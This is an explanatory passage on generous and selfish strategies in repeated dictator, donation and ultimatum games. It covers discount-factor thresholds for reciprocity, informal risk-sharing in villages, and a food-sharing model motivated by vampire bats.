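# Generous and selfish strategies in repeated proposer-responder games

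## The games, the roles and what counts as generous

In a proposer-responder game, one player (the proposer) decides how much of something to share with another (the responder). Economists use these games to study bargaining and fairness, and biologists use them to study how animals exchange help. In the repeated form, the players face this kind of decision many times, often switching roles. Vampire bats are the standard example from nature. A well-fed bat gives blood to a hungry one, which may return the favour on another night. A firm and a union that bargain over wages every few years are in a similar position.

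The main question is when a player who cares only about its own payoff does better by sharing than by keeping everything. Such a player has little or no reason to share when these games are played once. Repetition can give it a reason, but not under every arrangement of the roles.

### Three games, played once

The dictator game is the simplest of these games. The proposer receives a sum, say $10, and decides how to divide it, and the responder must accept the division. A selfish proposer keeps all $10. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, traces the first version in economics to a 1986 study by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, who gave students a hypothetical choice between splitting $20 evenly and keeping $18 of it.

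The prediction that the proposer keeps everything rests on the assumption that players care only about their own money. List points out that game theory does not need this assumption. An analyst could include a liking for giving in the payoffs and solve the game in the same way. Many people in experiments hand over part of the money, which casts doubt on the combination of selfish tastes and equilibrium play, but not necessarily on equilibrium play itself.

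In the donation game, the proposer, here called the donor, may pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, so sharing creates value. If c = $1 and b = $3, a donor who helps loses $1 and the recipient gains $3. A selfish donor who plays once does not help. Suppose two players each take one turn as donor. If both help, each ends with $2, and if neither does, each ends with nothing. If only one helps, the helper loses $1 and the other gains $3. Whatever the partner decides, a player saves $1 by not helping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as McAvoy and Hauert (2016) note in *Autocratic strategies for alternating games*, and much of the literature uses that game's terms, "cooperate" for helping and "defect" for not helping.

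Sharing a fixed $10 moves money from one player to the other without increasing the total. If two players take turns dividing it, and value money and time in the same way, one player's gain is always the other's loss. In the donation game, by contrast, two players who take turns helping can both come out ahead.

In the ultimatum game, the proposer offers a division of the $10 and the responder can veto it. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment in 1982. If offers come in whole dollars, a selfish responder accepts $1 because it is more than nothing. The proposer can predict this and has no reason to offer more.

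A responder who is offered zero gets nothing either way, so accepting and refusing are equally good. Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2024), in *Fairness in Multi-Proposer-Multi-Responder Ultimatum Game*, therefore find two solutions when money has a smallest unit. In the first, the proposer offers zero and the responder accepts. In the second, the proposer offers one unit because the responder would refuse zero. If the sum is perfectly divisible, only the first solution remains. A responder who refused zero but accepted anything above it would leave the proposer without a best offer, because any positive offer could be made slightly smaller.

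### Equilibrium and empty threats

The reasoning about the ultimatum game went further than Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The ultimatum game has many such equilibria. Suppose the responder's rule is to refuse anything under $5. The proposer's best reply is to offer exactly $5, and the responder then loses nothing by having the rule. The same is true for $2 or $8. Güth and Kocher (2013) observe in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that every possible division of the money is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium.

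If the proposer did offer $4, a responder who cares only about money would take it rather than carry out the threat to refuse. The rule of refusing survives only because the proposer never makes such an offer. The economist Reinhard Selten argued in 1965 that such equilibria are less reasonable than others, and his objection led to a stricter standard called subgame perfection. It requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that would never occur if the players followed their strategies. In the whole-dollar game, this standard leaves only the offers of $0 and $1.

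Threats matter even more when rounds repeat, because most reasons to share then depend on how the other player will respond to a failure to share.

### What changes when rounds repeat

With more than one round, a player can base its decisions on what happened earlier. A strategy is then a rule that specifies what to do next for each possible history.

Repetition alone doesn't give selfish players a reason to be generous if they know which round is last. Suppose two selfish players take turns as donor for exactly ten rounds, and both know it. The donor in round ten has nothing to gain by giving, so they withhold. The donor in round nine knows this will happen whatever they do, so they withhold too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both players withhold throughout. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, state the result for a donation game with changing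 partners: with a known last round, universal withholding is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if everybody can see everything. The argument doesn't apply to an open-ended game, because it has no last round to start from.

Theorists describe the weight of the future with the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. It has two readings. In the first, δ measures patience. At δ = 0.9 a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now, and $2 ten rounds away is worth about 70 cents. In the second reading players do not mind waiting, but the game may stop, and δ is the chance that there is another round. The second round then takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of rounds:

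1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1−δ)

If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1−δ), which is 2 at δ = 0.5, 10 at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99. If δ instead measures patience, 1/(1−δ) is the present value of receiving $1 in every round forever. Both readings lead to the same calculations for a player who maximises its expected payoff, so one symbol is used for both. If players are impatient and the game may also stop, δ is the product of the two numbers, so patience of 0.95 and a 0.9 chance of continuing give δ = 0.855.

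A long game also makes it harder to check for an equilibrium. A player might depart from its strategy in round 3, again in round 8 and in every tenth round after that, and there are too many such plans to check one by one. Under the single-deviation test (also called the one-shot deviation principle), it is enough to check departures in which one player changes its action in a single round and then returns to its strategy, while everyone else follows theirs. If no such departure, after any history, raises that player's payoff over the rest of the game, the strategies are a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

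Slantchev (2008) gives the proof for games of finite length in the lecture notes *Game Theory*. Suppose a player could gain from a longer string of departures. The last departure cannot raise the player's payoff by itself, so the player loses nothing by dropping it. The same is then true of the one before it, and so on until the player is back at the original strategy and no worse off, so the string gave no gain. An endless game may have no last departure, but the test still works if players add up discounted payoffs round by round, because payoffs far enough ahead barely affect the total.

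Two quick applications, with c = $1, b = $3 and two players who take turns as donor:

- Both players never help, whatever has happened. A donor who helps once pays $1 and gets nothing back, since the partner's rule ignores it. The departure does not pay, so never helping is an equilibrium at every value of δ.
- Both players always help, whatever has happened. A donor who skips one turn saves $1 and loses nothing later, again because the partner's rule ignores it. Unconditional help is not an equilibrium at any value of δ.

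Sharing can pass the test only if keeping leads to a later loss. The bluntest way to arrange this is grim trigger, in which a player shares until anyone fails to share and then never shares again.

### Who proposes next

The order of the roles determines how the proposer can later incur a loss or receive a return. The table shows four rounds for player A under each arrangement, where "A to B" means that A proposes and B responds.

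| Arrangement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | A to B | A to B | A to B | A to B |
| Strict alternation | A to B | B to A | A to B | B to A |
| Roles drawn at random (one possible run) | A to B | A to B | B to A | A to B |
| Alternation with a new partner each time | A to B | C to A | A to D | E to A |

When roles are fixed, the responder never proposes. In a dictator or donation game where each round's sum does not depend on earlier rounds, the responder then can neither reward nor punish the proposer, so repetition gives a selfish proposer no reason to share. In the ultimatum game, the responder can still veto offers. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, point out that a responder can reject low offers early on in the hope of better ones later.

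Under strict alternation today's responder is tomorrow's proposer. Besides the bats, Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, mention food exchange among Norway rats and capuchin monkeys, and dogs that took turns pulling a platform with food for each other. A round here means one decision by one proposer, so a player's own turns are two rounds apart and its next turn carries the weight δ², or 0.81 when δ is 0.9. Going first is also worth something. In a game with an expected length of ten rounds, the player who starts can expect about 5.26 turns as proposer and the other about 4.74. (Balabanova and colleagues count two successive decisions as one round, a common convention that changes what a given δ means.)

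McAvoy and Hauert regard random roles as more realistic than strict alternation for many animals, because alternation is hard to enforce. When roles are random, a donor who has just helped may have to donate again, even several times, before the partner's turn comes. If both players are equally likely to be the donor, the chance of getting that role in each of the next three rounds is one in eight. One player may also be more likely than the other to be the donor. Among male chimpanzees, for example, smaller subordinates groom dominant animals more often than the reverse.

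Zhu and colleagues have players alternate roles with new partners. After each round the donor becomes a recipient and the recipient becomes a donor, and no pair meets twice. Players therefore can't directly repay a helper or retaliate against a miser. Any return has to come from third parties, who need some way of learning what a player did before.

### Generous acts, generous strategies and forgiveness

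Researchers use "generous" in several senses. It can describe a single act, such as a donor paying $1 so that the recipient gets $3, but one act is little evidence of the rule the donor is following.

"Generous" can also describe a strategy that shares when proposing, whether always or on conditions. Tit-for-tat, which starts by sharing and then copies the other player's last decision, is generous in this sense even though it withholds from a player who withheld. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, call a strategy a "partner" if two players who both use it always help each other and neither can gain by switching to another strategy. Tit-for-tat qualifies if b exceeds c, the game goes on indefinitely without discounting and nobody makes mistakes, but always helping does not, for the reason given in the single-deviation test above.

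When players can make mistakes, "generous" can also have a narrower meaning, forgiving. Suppose two tit-for-tat players take turns and one fails to help by accident. The partner withholds help in reply, the first player copies that, and help stops until another accident restarts it. One remedy is for the reciprocating player to let some of the partner's lapses pass, which Wu and Axelrod (1995) call "generosity" in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They distinguish it from contrition, where the player who slipped accepts the punishment without retaliating. Only a strategy that would otherwise punish can forgive, so this meaning doesn't apply to a player who always helps. Grim trigger shares readily but never forgives.

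McAvoy and Hauert use "generous" in another sense, for strategies that enforce a fixed relation between the two players' payoffs that favours the opponent. The opposite is an "extortionate" strategy, which might ensure that its user earns twice what the opponent does. These definitions compare total payoffs and do not specify what a player does in any given round.

None of these uses implies a particular motive. A player who cares only about its own payoff can still share in every round, because sharing now brings it more later. Zhu and colleagues prove that in their open-ended game with public records, donors who maximise only their own payoff can keep helping even strangers in equilibrium if δ is high enough. "Selfish strategy" likewise describes conduct, namely keeping as much as possible whenever proposing. It may well be the worse choice for a self-interested player, and a player who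 cares about others might keep everything in some round to discipline a partner.

### Many pies or one

The games above are easy to confuse with a famous bargaining model in which players also alternate as proposer. In Rubinstein (1982), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, two players take turns proposing how to divide one pie. If the responder refuses, the responder makes the next offer for the same pie. The game ends at the first acceptance.

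Let x be the amount a proposer keeps from a $10 pie when both players have the same discount factor, δ. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and keeps x, which is worth δx now. The first proposer therefore offers just enough to match that, so 10 − x = δx and x = 10/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.8, the players agree immediately, with $5.56 for the proposer and $4.44 for the responder. The responder gets nearly half only because they could refuse and make a counter-offer. The proposer is not returning a favour or hoping for one, and there is no later pie from which either player could reward the other.

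*Repeated bargaining* (Rachmilevitch, 2017) combines the two problems. A new pie arrives every period and a fair draw picks the proposer. If the responder refuses, the players bargain over the disputed pie as in Rubinstein's model, and every pie that arrives in the meantime is lost. Suppose the average pie is $10 and δ is again 0.8. The proposer then takes the whole of any pie up to $5, and keeps $7.78 of a $10 pie, compared with $5.56 in the one-pie model. Future pies weaken the responder because a refusal puts the next pie at risk. The result covers only stationary strategies, in which players ignore how anyone behaved in earlier periods. A proposer who offers more today therefore cannot expect anything in return when the roles change.

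## What the proposer gives up now and what comes back later

A proposer who shares gives up some payoff now and may get some back when the roles change. A player who cares only about its own payoff has to decide whether that return is large enough, and comes soon enough, to make up for the loss.

### Taking turns as donor

Take the donation game under strict alternation, and let both players use grim trigger. The current donor pays c in this round, receives b in the next, pays c again in the round after that, and so on. With the discount factor δ, this stream is worth

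−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²)

The right-hand side comes from grouping the rounds in pairs. Each pair is worth −c + δb to the player who starts it as donor, and each pair's weight is δ² times that of the pair before it.

A donor who withholds saves c, but nobody helps again, so this player gets 0 now and in every later round. Sharing is at least as good as withholding if

δ ≥ c/b

With c = $1 and b = $5, the threshold c/b is 0.2. At δ = 0.5, helping is worth (2.50 − 1)/0.75 = $2 to the donor, and withholding is worth nothing. At δ = 0.1, helping is worth about −$0.51, so the donor does better to keep the dollar. Under grim trigger, neither player helps again once somebody has withheld, and never helping is an equilibrium at every δ. Grim trigger therefore passes the single-deviation test after every history if δ is at least c/b.

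The threshold is low because the donor only has to compare one loss now with one benefit in the next round. Zhu and colleagues derive the same formula for donors who get a new partner every time, as long as everyone can see what everyone else has done.

No strategy can sustain help in every round at a lower δ than grim trigger can. A donor can always get at least 0 by withholding for the rest of the game, and grim trigger holds a defector to exactly 0, so no punishment could be harsher.

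The threat of never helping again may seem implausible, since both players would gain from making up after a lapse. Under strict alternation they can use a much milder rule, in which a player who withholds loses only the next gift and then both go back to helping. A player who withholds keeps c now but loses a gift worth δb in the next round, so the threshold for δ is still c/b.

### When chance picks the donor

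Now let a coin toss pick the donor before each round. A donor who helps pays c and can expect (b − c)/2 in every later round, because each player gives half the time and receives half the time. The weights of all later rounds add up to δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). Helping pays if

c ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (b − c)/2, or δ ≥ 2c/(b + c)

With the same $1 and $5, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Players still give and receive as often on average, but a donor may have to wait longer to receive anything.

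The roles may also be lopsided. If a player is the donor with probability q, it receives b with probability 1 − q and pays c with probability q in each later round. The same calculation gives

δ ≥ c/[(1 − q)(b + c)]

At q = 0.8 this threshold is 0.83. The partner, who is the donor only one time in five, has a threshold of 0.21. Both must be willing to help, so the higher threshold applies.

The frequent donor has little incentive to keep sharing because it gains little from the arrangement. In an average round, it pays $0.80 and receives $1.00, a gain of $0.20, while its partner gains $3.80. At δ = 0.83, the later rounds have a combined weight of about 5, so the frequent donor's future gains are worth about $1, just enough to cover the cost of helping now. If q exceeds b/(b + c), here five-sixths, the frequent donor pays more than it receives on average, and no δ is high enough to sustain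 sharing.

The table gives the thresholds for c = $1 and four sizes of benefit. The last column is for the frequent donor.

| Benefit b | Strict alternation | Coin toss | Donor 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | none below 1 |
| $3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | none below 1 |
| $5 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| $10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

When one player is the donor more often than the other, the two can still cooperate below these thresholds if help comes in smaller portions. Suppose b is $5, δ is 0.7, and the frequent donor gives only part of the full help each time, while the partner always gives in full. The frequent donor is then willing to give at most 81% of the full amount. The partner still gains about $3 a round, so it is in the partner's interest to accept.

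Unequal roles also work against generosity in the model from *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing* (Mazzolini and Celani, 2019). But sharing benefits the sharer there for a different reason, which is that it keeps the partner fit to gather food.

### Dividing a fixed sum

The result changes completely in the dictator game, where sharing only moves money.

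Suppose two players take turns dividing $1, with discount factor δ. If they always split it equally, each gets 50 cents per round, worth 1/[2(1 − δ)] in total. If both always keep everything, the current proposer gets $1 now and in every second round after that, worth 1/(1 − δ²). At δ = 0.9, equal sharing is worth $5.00 to the current proposer and keeping everything is worth $5.26. At δ = 0.99, the figures are $50.00 and $50.25. Equal sharing is worth at least as much only if (1 + δ)/2 is at least 1, which is impossible for any δ below 1.

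The donation-game formula gives the same answer. A proposer who shares equally gives up 50 cents and the responder gains 50 cents, so c = b and the threshold c/b is 1. Mazzolini and Celani point out that this equality normally rules out cooperation through reciprocity. Even if the partner is certain to return the favour, the proposer later gets back only the 50 cents they gave up.

By keeping everything on its own turns, the current proposer can guarantee itself 1/(1 − δ²) whatever the other player does. The responder can guarantee itself δ/(1 − δ²) in the same way, starting one round later. These amounts add up to 1/(1 − δ), the value of all the money in the game, so no equilibrium can give either player more than its guaranteed amount after any history. A proposer who gives something away therefore cannot be repaid for it, even with more elaborate rewards and punishments.

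This argument assumes that the players discount the future at the same rate. It also assumes that every extra dollar is worth as much as the last, which is often wrong.

### When the second half is worth less than the first

Food is worth more to someone who has not eaten than to someone who has, so moving some from the fed person to the hungry one creates value, even though the total amount of food stays the same.

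Let u(x) be the value of receiving the amount x in one round, with u(0) = 0. Under strict alternation, equal sharing is worth u(1/2)/(1 − δ) to the current proposer and keeping is worth u(1)/(1 − δ²). Sharing is at least as good if

δ ≥ u(1)/u(1/2) − 1

If value grows in proportion to the amount, u(1) is twice u(1/2) and the threshold is 1, as before. If value instead grows with the square root of the amount, half a dollar has 71% of the value of a whole dollar, and the threshold is 1/0.707 − 1 = 0.41.

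This is the donation game again, with cost and benefit measured in value instead of money. Sharing equally lowers the proposer's value from 1 to 0.707, a loss of 0.293, and raises the responder's from 0 to 0.707. The ratio c/b is therefore 0.293/0.707, or 0.41. If a coin toss picks the proposer, the formula 2c/(b + c) gives 0.59.

Sharing is easier to sustain when extra money loses its value faster. For u(x) = x^a, the threshold under strict alternation is 2^a − 1. It is 0.74 at a = 0.8, where extra money loses value slowly, and 0.19 at a = 0.25, where it loses value quickly.

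### Insurance without contracts

Economists have studied this problem in poor farming villages, where households help each other through bad times with gifts and loans that no court would enforce. The household with the good harvest is the proposer and the one with the bad harvest is the responder, so the roles depend on the weather. Diminishing value leads to risk aversion here, because a household that values each extra unit of income less than the last prefers a steady income to a variable one with the same average.

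Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, model two self-interested households with independent incomes and find the best arrangement they can sustain as an equilibrium. Because their incomes are independent, both households may have a bad year at once, leaving neither with much to give. The case above, where total income is always $1 and only its owner changes, is the simplest to calculate.

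Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, gives an example with the square-root valuation, a coin toss for the whole income and δ = 0.5. Equal sharing fails because δ is below the required threshold of 0.59. Under strict alternation, the threshold is 0.41, so equal sharing would succeed. The players can't sustain any other constant division either, such as 60 cents for one and 40 for the other in every round, because in symmetric cases like this, if any constant division is sustainable, the equal one is too.

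The players can still share in part. Say that whoever receives the dollar hands over t of it. At δ = 0.5 all the later rounds together weigh as much as the present one, so the lucky player will go along if

√(1 − t) + [√(1 − t) + √t]/2 ≥ 1 + 1/2

At t = 0.36 both sides equal 1.5, and at t = 0.5 the left side is only 1.41. So the lucky player can hand over up to 36 cents, which leaves incomes of 64 and 36 cents instead of 100 and 0. At δ = 0.3 the lucky player will give at most about 12 cents.

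Charness and Genicot (2008) explain in *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment* that δ generally has two thresholds. Below the lower one the players cannot share at all, between the two they can share in part, and above the upper one they can insure each other fully. In the square-root example the lower threshold is zero, because the first cent is worth so much to someone who has nothing. Kocherlakota (1996) shows in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* that, under the best sustainable arrangement, sufficiently patient players are fully insured in the long run, while less patient ones always carry some risk.

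Bell, Gersbach and Haller (2024), in *Mutual Insurance in the Village and Beyond*, put the lucky player's choice in a general form. Let L be the value that this player loses by giving now, and G the average gain per later round from being insured. Giving pays if L ≤ G × δ/(1 − δ), or

δ ≥ L/(L + G)

The coin-toss thresholds above are all cases of this formula. If either player values money in proportion to its amount, that player gains nothing from steadier income, so G is zero and full insurance on these terms is impossible. Slight risk aversion may not be enough either. For u(x) = x^a, Bell and colleagues find that full insurance fails whenever a is at least δ. At δ = 0.9, for example, it fails for a player with a = 0.95.

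Their model also qualifies the point about frequent donors. If one household receives the dollar 80% of the time and both have the square-root valuation, the frequent earner would refuse an equal split at any δ. It would get a steady value of 0.71 per round from splitting, but it averages 0.8 on its own.

Bell and colleagues instead let each household keep its own average in every round, here 80 cents for one and 20 cents for the other. The frequent earner gives up only 20 cents when it has the dollar and receives 80 cents when it doesn't, and its threshold is 0.53. The rare earner must give up 80 cents when it has the dollar. Its threshold is 0.69, so it is now the harder one to hold to the arrangement. A frequent proposer is difficult to keep in the arrangement if it must give as much each time as the other player does, but less so if the division reflects how often each one earns.

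When incomes vary in more complicated ways, the players can do better by keeping track of past transfers. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, compare the result to informal credit. A household that gives a lot today can expect better terms later, which makes it willing to give more. The best arrangement changes these terms only when a household is tempted to leave, and then shifts them in that household's favour by just enough to make it stay.

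Ligon and colleagues tested this model on consumption data from three Indian villages. It predicted consumption better than either full insurance or a model in which transfers ignore the past. It also explained how a household's consumption moved with its income, but it explained differences between households less well, since richer ones consumed less than it predicted. In the model, households that break an arrangement can face social penalties as well as the loss of future help. The good fit is therefore evidence that weak enforcement limits sharing, but not that the prospect of future help alone sustains these arrangements.

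Charness and Genicot isolated that prospect in a laboratory. They matched participants in pairs, and in each round a random draw gave one of them an extra 200 units on top of a fixed income. Both could then transfer money to the other. After each round, the pair continued with probability 0.8 in some sessions and 0.9 in others. The experimenters paid participants for only one round, drawn at random at the end. If every round had counted, good and bad luck would have partly evened out over the session, and participants would have needed insurance less.

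Participants who received the 200 units gave away 23.71 on average when the chance of another round was 0.8, and 49.49 when it was 0.9. Altruism alone would not explain why transfers doubled. More risk-averse participants also gave more, as the theory predicts.

Players gave less than self-interest would have allowed, at least for those with the square-root valuation. When both players in a pair had a fixed income of 70, such players could have sustained a transfer of about 73 units at δ = 0.8 and the full 100 at δ = 0.9. Actual transfers in these pairs averaged 28 and 55, respectively. Contrary to the theory, participants who had not received the 200 units often gave something too, and unequal fixed incomes reduced transfers instead of increasing them.

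In groups of more than two, the threat of exclusion has another weakness. Bold, in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, objects that the standard models let a whole group agree on how to share but assume that a breakaway subgroup cannot. Households that can leave together and keep insuring each other lose less by leaving, so the original group has to offer them better terms.

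### A known last round

Every threshold so far assumes that there may always be another round. If both players know which round is last, selfish players have no reason to share in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first, as in the ten-round example. With c = $1 and b = $5, ten rounds of help would leave each player with $20, but two selfish players end up with nothing.

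Greater patience does not solve this, because the last donor has nothing left to gain even at δ = 1. The same argument applies to insurance, because a lucky household in the last round has no future bad luck to insure against.

This argument still applies when the end is uncertain, as long as there is a latest possible round. Suppose the game continues with probability 0.9 after each round but stops after round 20 at the latest. The donor in round 20 withholds, so the donor in round 19 withholds too, and so on back to the first round, even though the game will probably end well before round 20. Without such a limit, grim trigger sustains sharing with these payoffs if the chance of another round never falls below 0.2, even if that chance varies.

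Experimenters have to keep participants from guessing when a session will end. Charness and Genicot ended each match at random for this reason. They also advertised sessions of 90 minutes but planned them to last 60, so that nobody would expect the end as it approached.

Even a small outside penalty can also stop the unravelling. Ligon and colleagues note that the social penalties in their model have this effect when the number of rounds is finite. Suppose that donors can give help in part, that δ is 0.9 and that breaking the arrangement brings embarrassment worth 10 cents. Working back from the end:

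- The donor in the last round will spend up to 10 cents to avoid embarrassment. At five to one, this gives the recipient 50 cents.
- The donor in the round before can expect those 50 cents, worth 45 cents now, and also wants to avoid embarrassment. This player will spend up to 55 cents, which gives the recipient $2.75.
- The donor in the round before that can expect $2.75, worth about $2.48 now, and is willing to pay the full dollar. All earlier donors are willing too.

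A penalty far too small to make anyone give a full dollar can therefore sustain full help in every round but the last two.

Doubt about the partner can have a similar effect. Suppose the donor in round nine thinks the partner might return a favour even in the last round. With no discounting, helping at least breaks even on average if the chance of this is one in five or more, since it costs $1 and may bring back $5. A selfish partner then has a reason to help in earlier rounds, to avoid revealing that it will not return the last favour.

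Unravelling also requires the last round to have only one equilibrium outcome. In the whole-dollar ultimatum game, offers of $0 and $1 are both equilibrium outcomes of the last round, so the players can make the last offer depend on what happened before.

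## Sharing that keeps the partner able to provide

The thresholds so far assume that the partner always has something to divide on its turn. This is often untrue of food, because an animal that goes hungry tonight may be too weak to hunt tomorrow. A proposer may then benefit from feeding the responder even if the responder never rewards generosity or punishes greed.

Mazzolini and Celani built a game on this idea, with vampire bats in mind. Their players are greedy, meaning each maximises only its own discounted food intake.

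### One round, step by step

Each round has four steps:

1. A random draw picks the proposer. If the roles are equal, each player has an even chance.
2. The proposer looks for food. A healthy proposer brings back a full catch, and an exhausted one brings back nothing.
3. The proposer divides the catch. It either splits it equally or keeps the fraction (1 + g)/2 and leaves (1 − g)/2 for the responder. At g = 0.5 a selfish proposer keeps three quarters, and at g = 1 it keeps everything.
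4. Each player's meal determines its health in the next round. A player who ate at least half of a full catch is healthy, and a player who ate less is exhausted.

(Mazzolini and Celani write δ for the quantity g and γ for the discount factor.)

An exhausted player recovers if its partner proposes again and splits equally. But if the draw picks an exhausted player as proposer, neither player eats. Both are then exhausted, and no food ever arrives again. A proposer who keeps the larger portion is therefore gambling that it will also be the next proposer.

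Unlike a tit-for-tat player, players in this game don't have to remember what their partner did earlier. Mazzolini and Celani write that a bat only needs to recognise its partner's state of health. The players need even less information than that, because an equal split makes the partner healthy and a selfish split exhausts it, whatever its condition was before.

### Why a greedy player shares

Suppose a full catch is 10 units of food, with equal roles, g = 0.5 and δ = 0.6. If both players always split equally, each eats 5 units per round, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5 units in total. A proposer who keeps 7.5 units gains 2.5 now, but half the time the exhausted partner is the next proposer and all later food is lost. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 × 12.5 = 3.75 units, so the proposer does better by splitting equally. At δ = 0.4 the expected loss is 1.67 units, so the proposer does better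 by keeping the larger portion.

In fractions of a full catch, the gain from one selfish division is g/2. The expected loss is the discount factor, times the one-half chance that the partner proposes next, times the value of all later food, 1/[2(1 − δ)]. Sharing pays if

g/2 ≤ δ/[4(1 − δ)], or δ ≥ 2g/(1 + 2g)

The threshold is 0.17 at g = 0.1, 0.50 at g = 0.5 and 0.67 at g = 1.

Sharing in this game also determines whether there will be anything to divide later, unlike in the ordinary repeated dictator game. At δ = 0.9, two players who share can together expect food worth ten full catches, while two selfish players can expect only 1.8 because their supply ends the first time the turn passes to the other player.

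Mazzolini and Celani checked that sharing pays because food affects health. In one variant, chance sometimes sets a player's health regardless of what it ate. The more often this happens, the higher δ must be for sharing to pay, and if food has no effect on health, only selfishness remains. In another variant, the responder can refuse the division. This doesn't change the result, because a refusal leaves both players hungry and exhausted, so the responder accepts whatever the proposer leaves.

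### Two selfish players can also be in equilibrium

The calculation above assumed that the partner shares too. If the partner instead always keeps the larger portion, feeding it benefits the first player less, because the meal it leaves on its turn will be too small to keep the first player healthy.

With equal roles, g = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, sharing reduces the proposer's immediate payoff by 1.5 units. Keeping the partner healthy brings an expected 2.5 units later if the partner is a sharer, but only 1.17 if the partner is selfish, so the proposer should share with a sharer and be selfish with a selfish partner. Mutual sharing and mutual selfishness are both equilibria. Each player can expect 10 units under mutual sharing, while under mutual selfishness the current proposer can expect 8.67 and the responder 4.67.

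With equal roles, mutual selfishness is an equilibrium up to δ = 2g. At g = 0.3, mutual selfishness is an equilibrium up to δ = 0.6 and mutual sharing is an equilibrium from δ = 0.375, so both are equilibria between these values. If g is 0.5 or more, mutual selfishness is an equilibrium at every δ below 1.

Mazzolini and Celani derive both equilibria in an appendix and prove that both players earn more from sharing wherever the equilibria coexist. Their main diagram colours this whole overlap as generous, so it shows only the better equilibrium there, which two players who start out selfish may not reach.

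### When one player proposes more often

Let s measure the imbalance of roles, so that player 1 proposes with probability (1 + s)/2. At s = 0 the roles are equal, and at s = 0.8 player 1 proposes nine times out of ten. (If s is negative, player 2 is the frequent proposer and the results are the same with the names exchanged.) The general conditions are:

- Both players share in equilibrium if δ ≥ 2g/(1 − |s| + 2g).
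- Both are selfish in equilibrium if δ ≤ 2g/(1 + |s|).
- The frequent proposer is selfish and the other player shares if |s| exceeds g and δ lies between 2g/(1 + |s|) and 2g/(1 − |s| + 2g).

Mazzolini and Celani call the last case exploitation. The table gives the ranges of δ for a few values.

| Imbalance s | Inequality g | Both share | Both selfish | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | from 0.375 | up to 0.60 | never |
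| 0 | 0.5 | from 0.50 | any δ | never |
| 0 | 1 | from 0.67 | any δ | never |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | from 0.83 | up to 0.56 | 0.56 to 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 1 | from 0.91 | any δ | never |

The values s = 0.8, g = 0.5 and δ = 0.7 fall in the range for exploitation. The frequent proposer gains 2.5 units by keeping three quarters of the catch. This exhausts its partner, but it has only a one-in-ten chance of needing that partner in the next round, so its expected loss is 1.34 units. The rare proposer would also gain 2.5 units by being selfish, but it would exhaust the player who does nearly all the hunting and lose an expected 4.26 units, even though it can get at most a quarter of each catch from that player. The rare proposer therefore shares with a partner who does not share with it, and neither can gain by changing its behaviour.

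At g = 1 the exploited player would get nothing at all, and would have no reason to keep the other one healthy.

However, exploitation in this model cannot last. The frequent proposer's first selfish division leaves the rare proposer exhausted, and the food supply ends as soon as the rare proposer's turn comes. The rare proposer has a one-in-ten chance of a turn each round, so this takes ten rounds on average, if nothing else ends the game first. The rare proposer can act on its generosity only before the frequent proposer has had a turn. The equilibrium therefore poorly represents a long relationship in which a subordinate animal keeps giving to a dominant one.

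### Too little food and too much

Sharing also depends on the size of the catch. Let a be the size of a full catch and θ the amount a player must eat to stay healthy. For sharing to be an equilibrium at any δ, half the catch must be enough for the responder, and the portion a selfish proposer leaves must be too small. Together these conditions give

1 − g < 2θ/a ≤ 1

Suppose a player needs 5 units and g is 0.5. Sharing then helps the proposer only if the catch is at least 10 units and less than 20. If the catch is 8, an equal split leaves each player with 4 and exhausts them both, so the proposer weakens itself and gains nothing. If the catch is 20, the quarter that a selfish proposer leaves is already enough to keep the partner healthy, so the proposer can keep the rest without losing anything later.

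Generosity therefore fails both when food is scarce and when it is plentiful, though selfishness does less harm when food is plentiful because nobody goes hungry. A smaller g lowers the δ needed for sharing but also narrows the range of suitable catches. At g = 0.1, the range is only 10 to about 11 units. At g = 1, it has no upper limit, because a partner who gets nothing is exhausted however large the catch.

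Mazzolini and Celani point to chimpanzees in the Taï National Park, which share more after catching an adult colobus monkey than after catching an infant. This observation fits the lower limit but does not test the upper one. Mazzolini and Celani also speculate that societies able to store wealth may have passed the upper limit, while Bushmen groups, for whom sharing protects against bad times, have not.

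### Hungry nights in a bat roost

Common vampire bats feed only on blood and die after about 70 hours without it (Carter, 2015, *Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats*). A hunting bat usually gets either a large meal or nothing. In a sample of 598 wild bats, 18% had failed to feed on a given night. *Reciprocal Altruism Between Male Vampire Bats, Desmodus Rotundus* (Denault and McFarlane, 1995) puts the figure for adults at about 8%. If bad nights were independent, an adult would still fail to feed two nights in a row about twice a year, and some of these bats live for 16 years.

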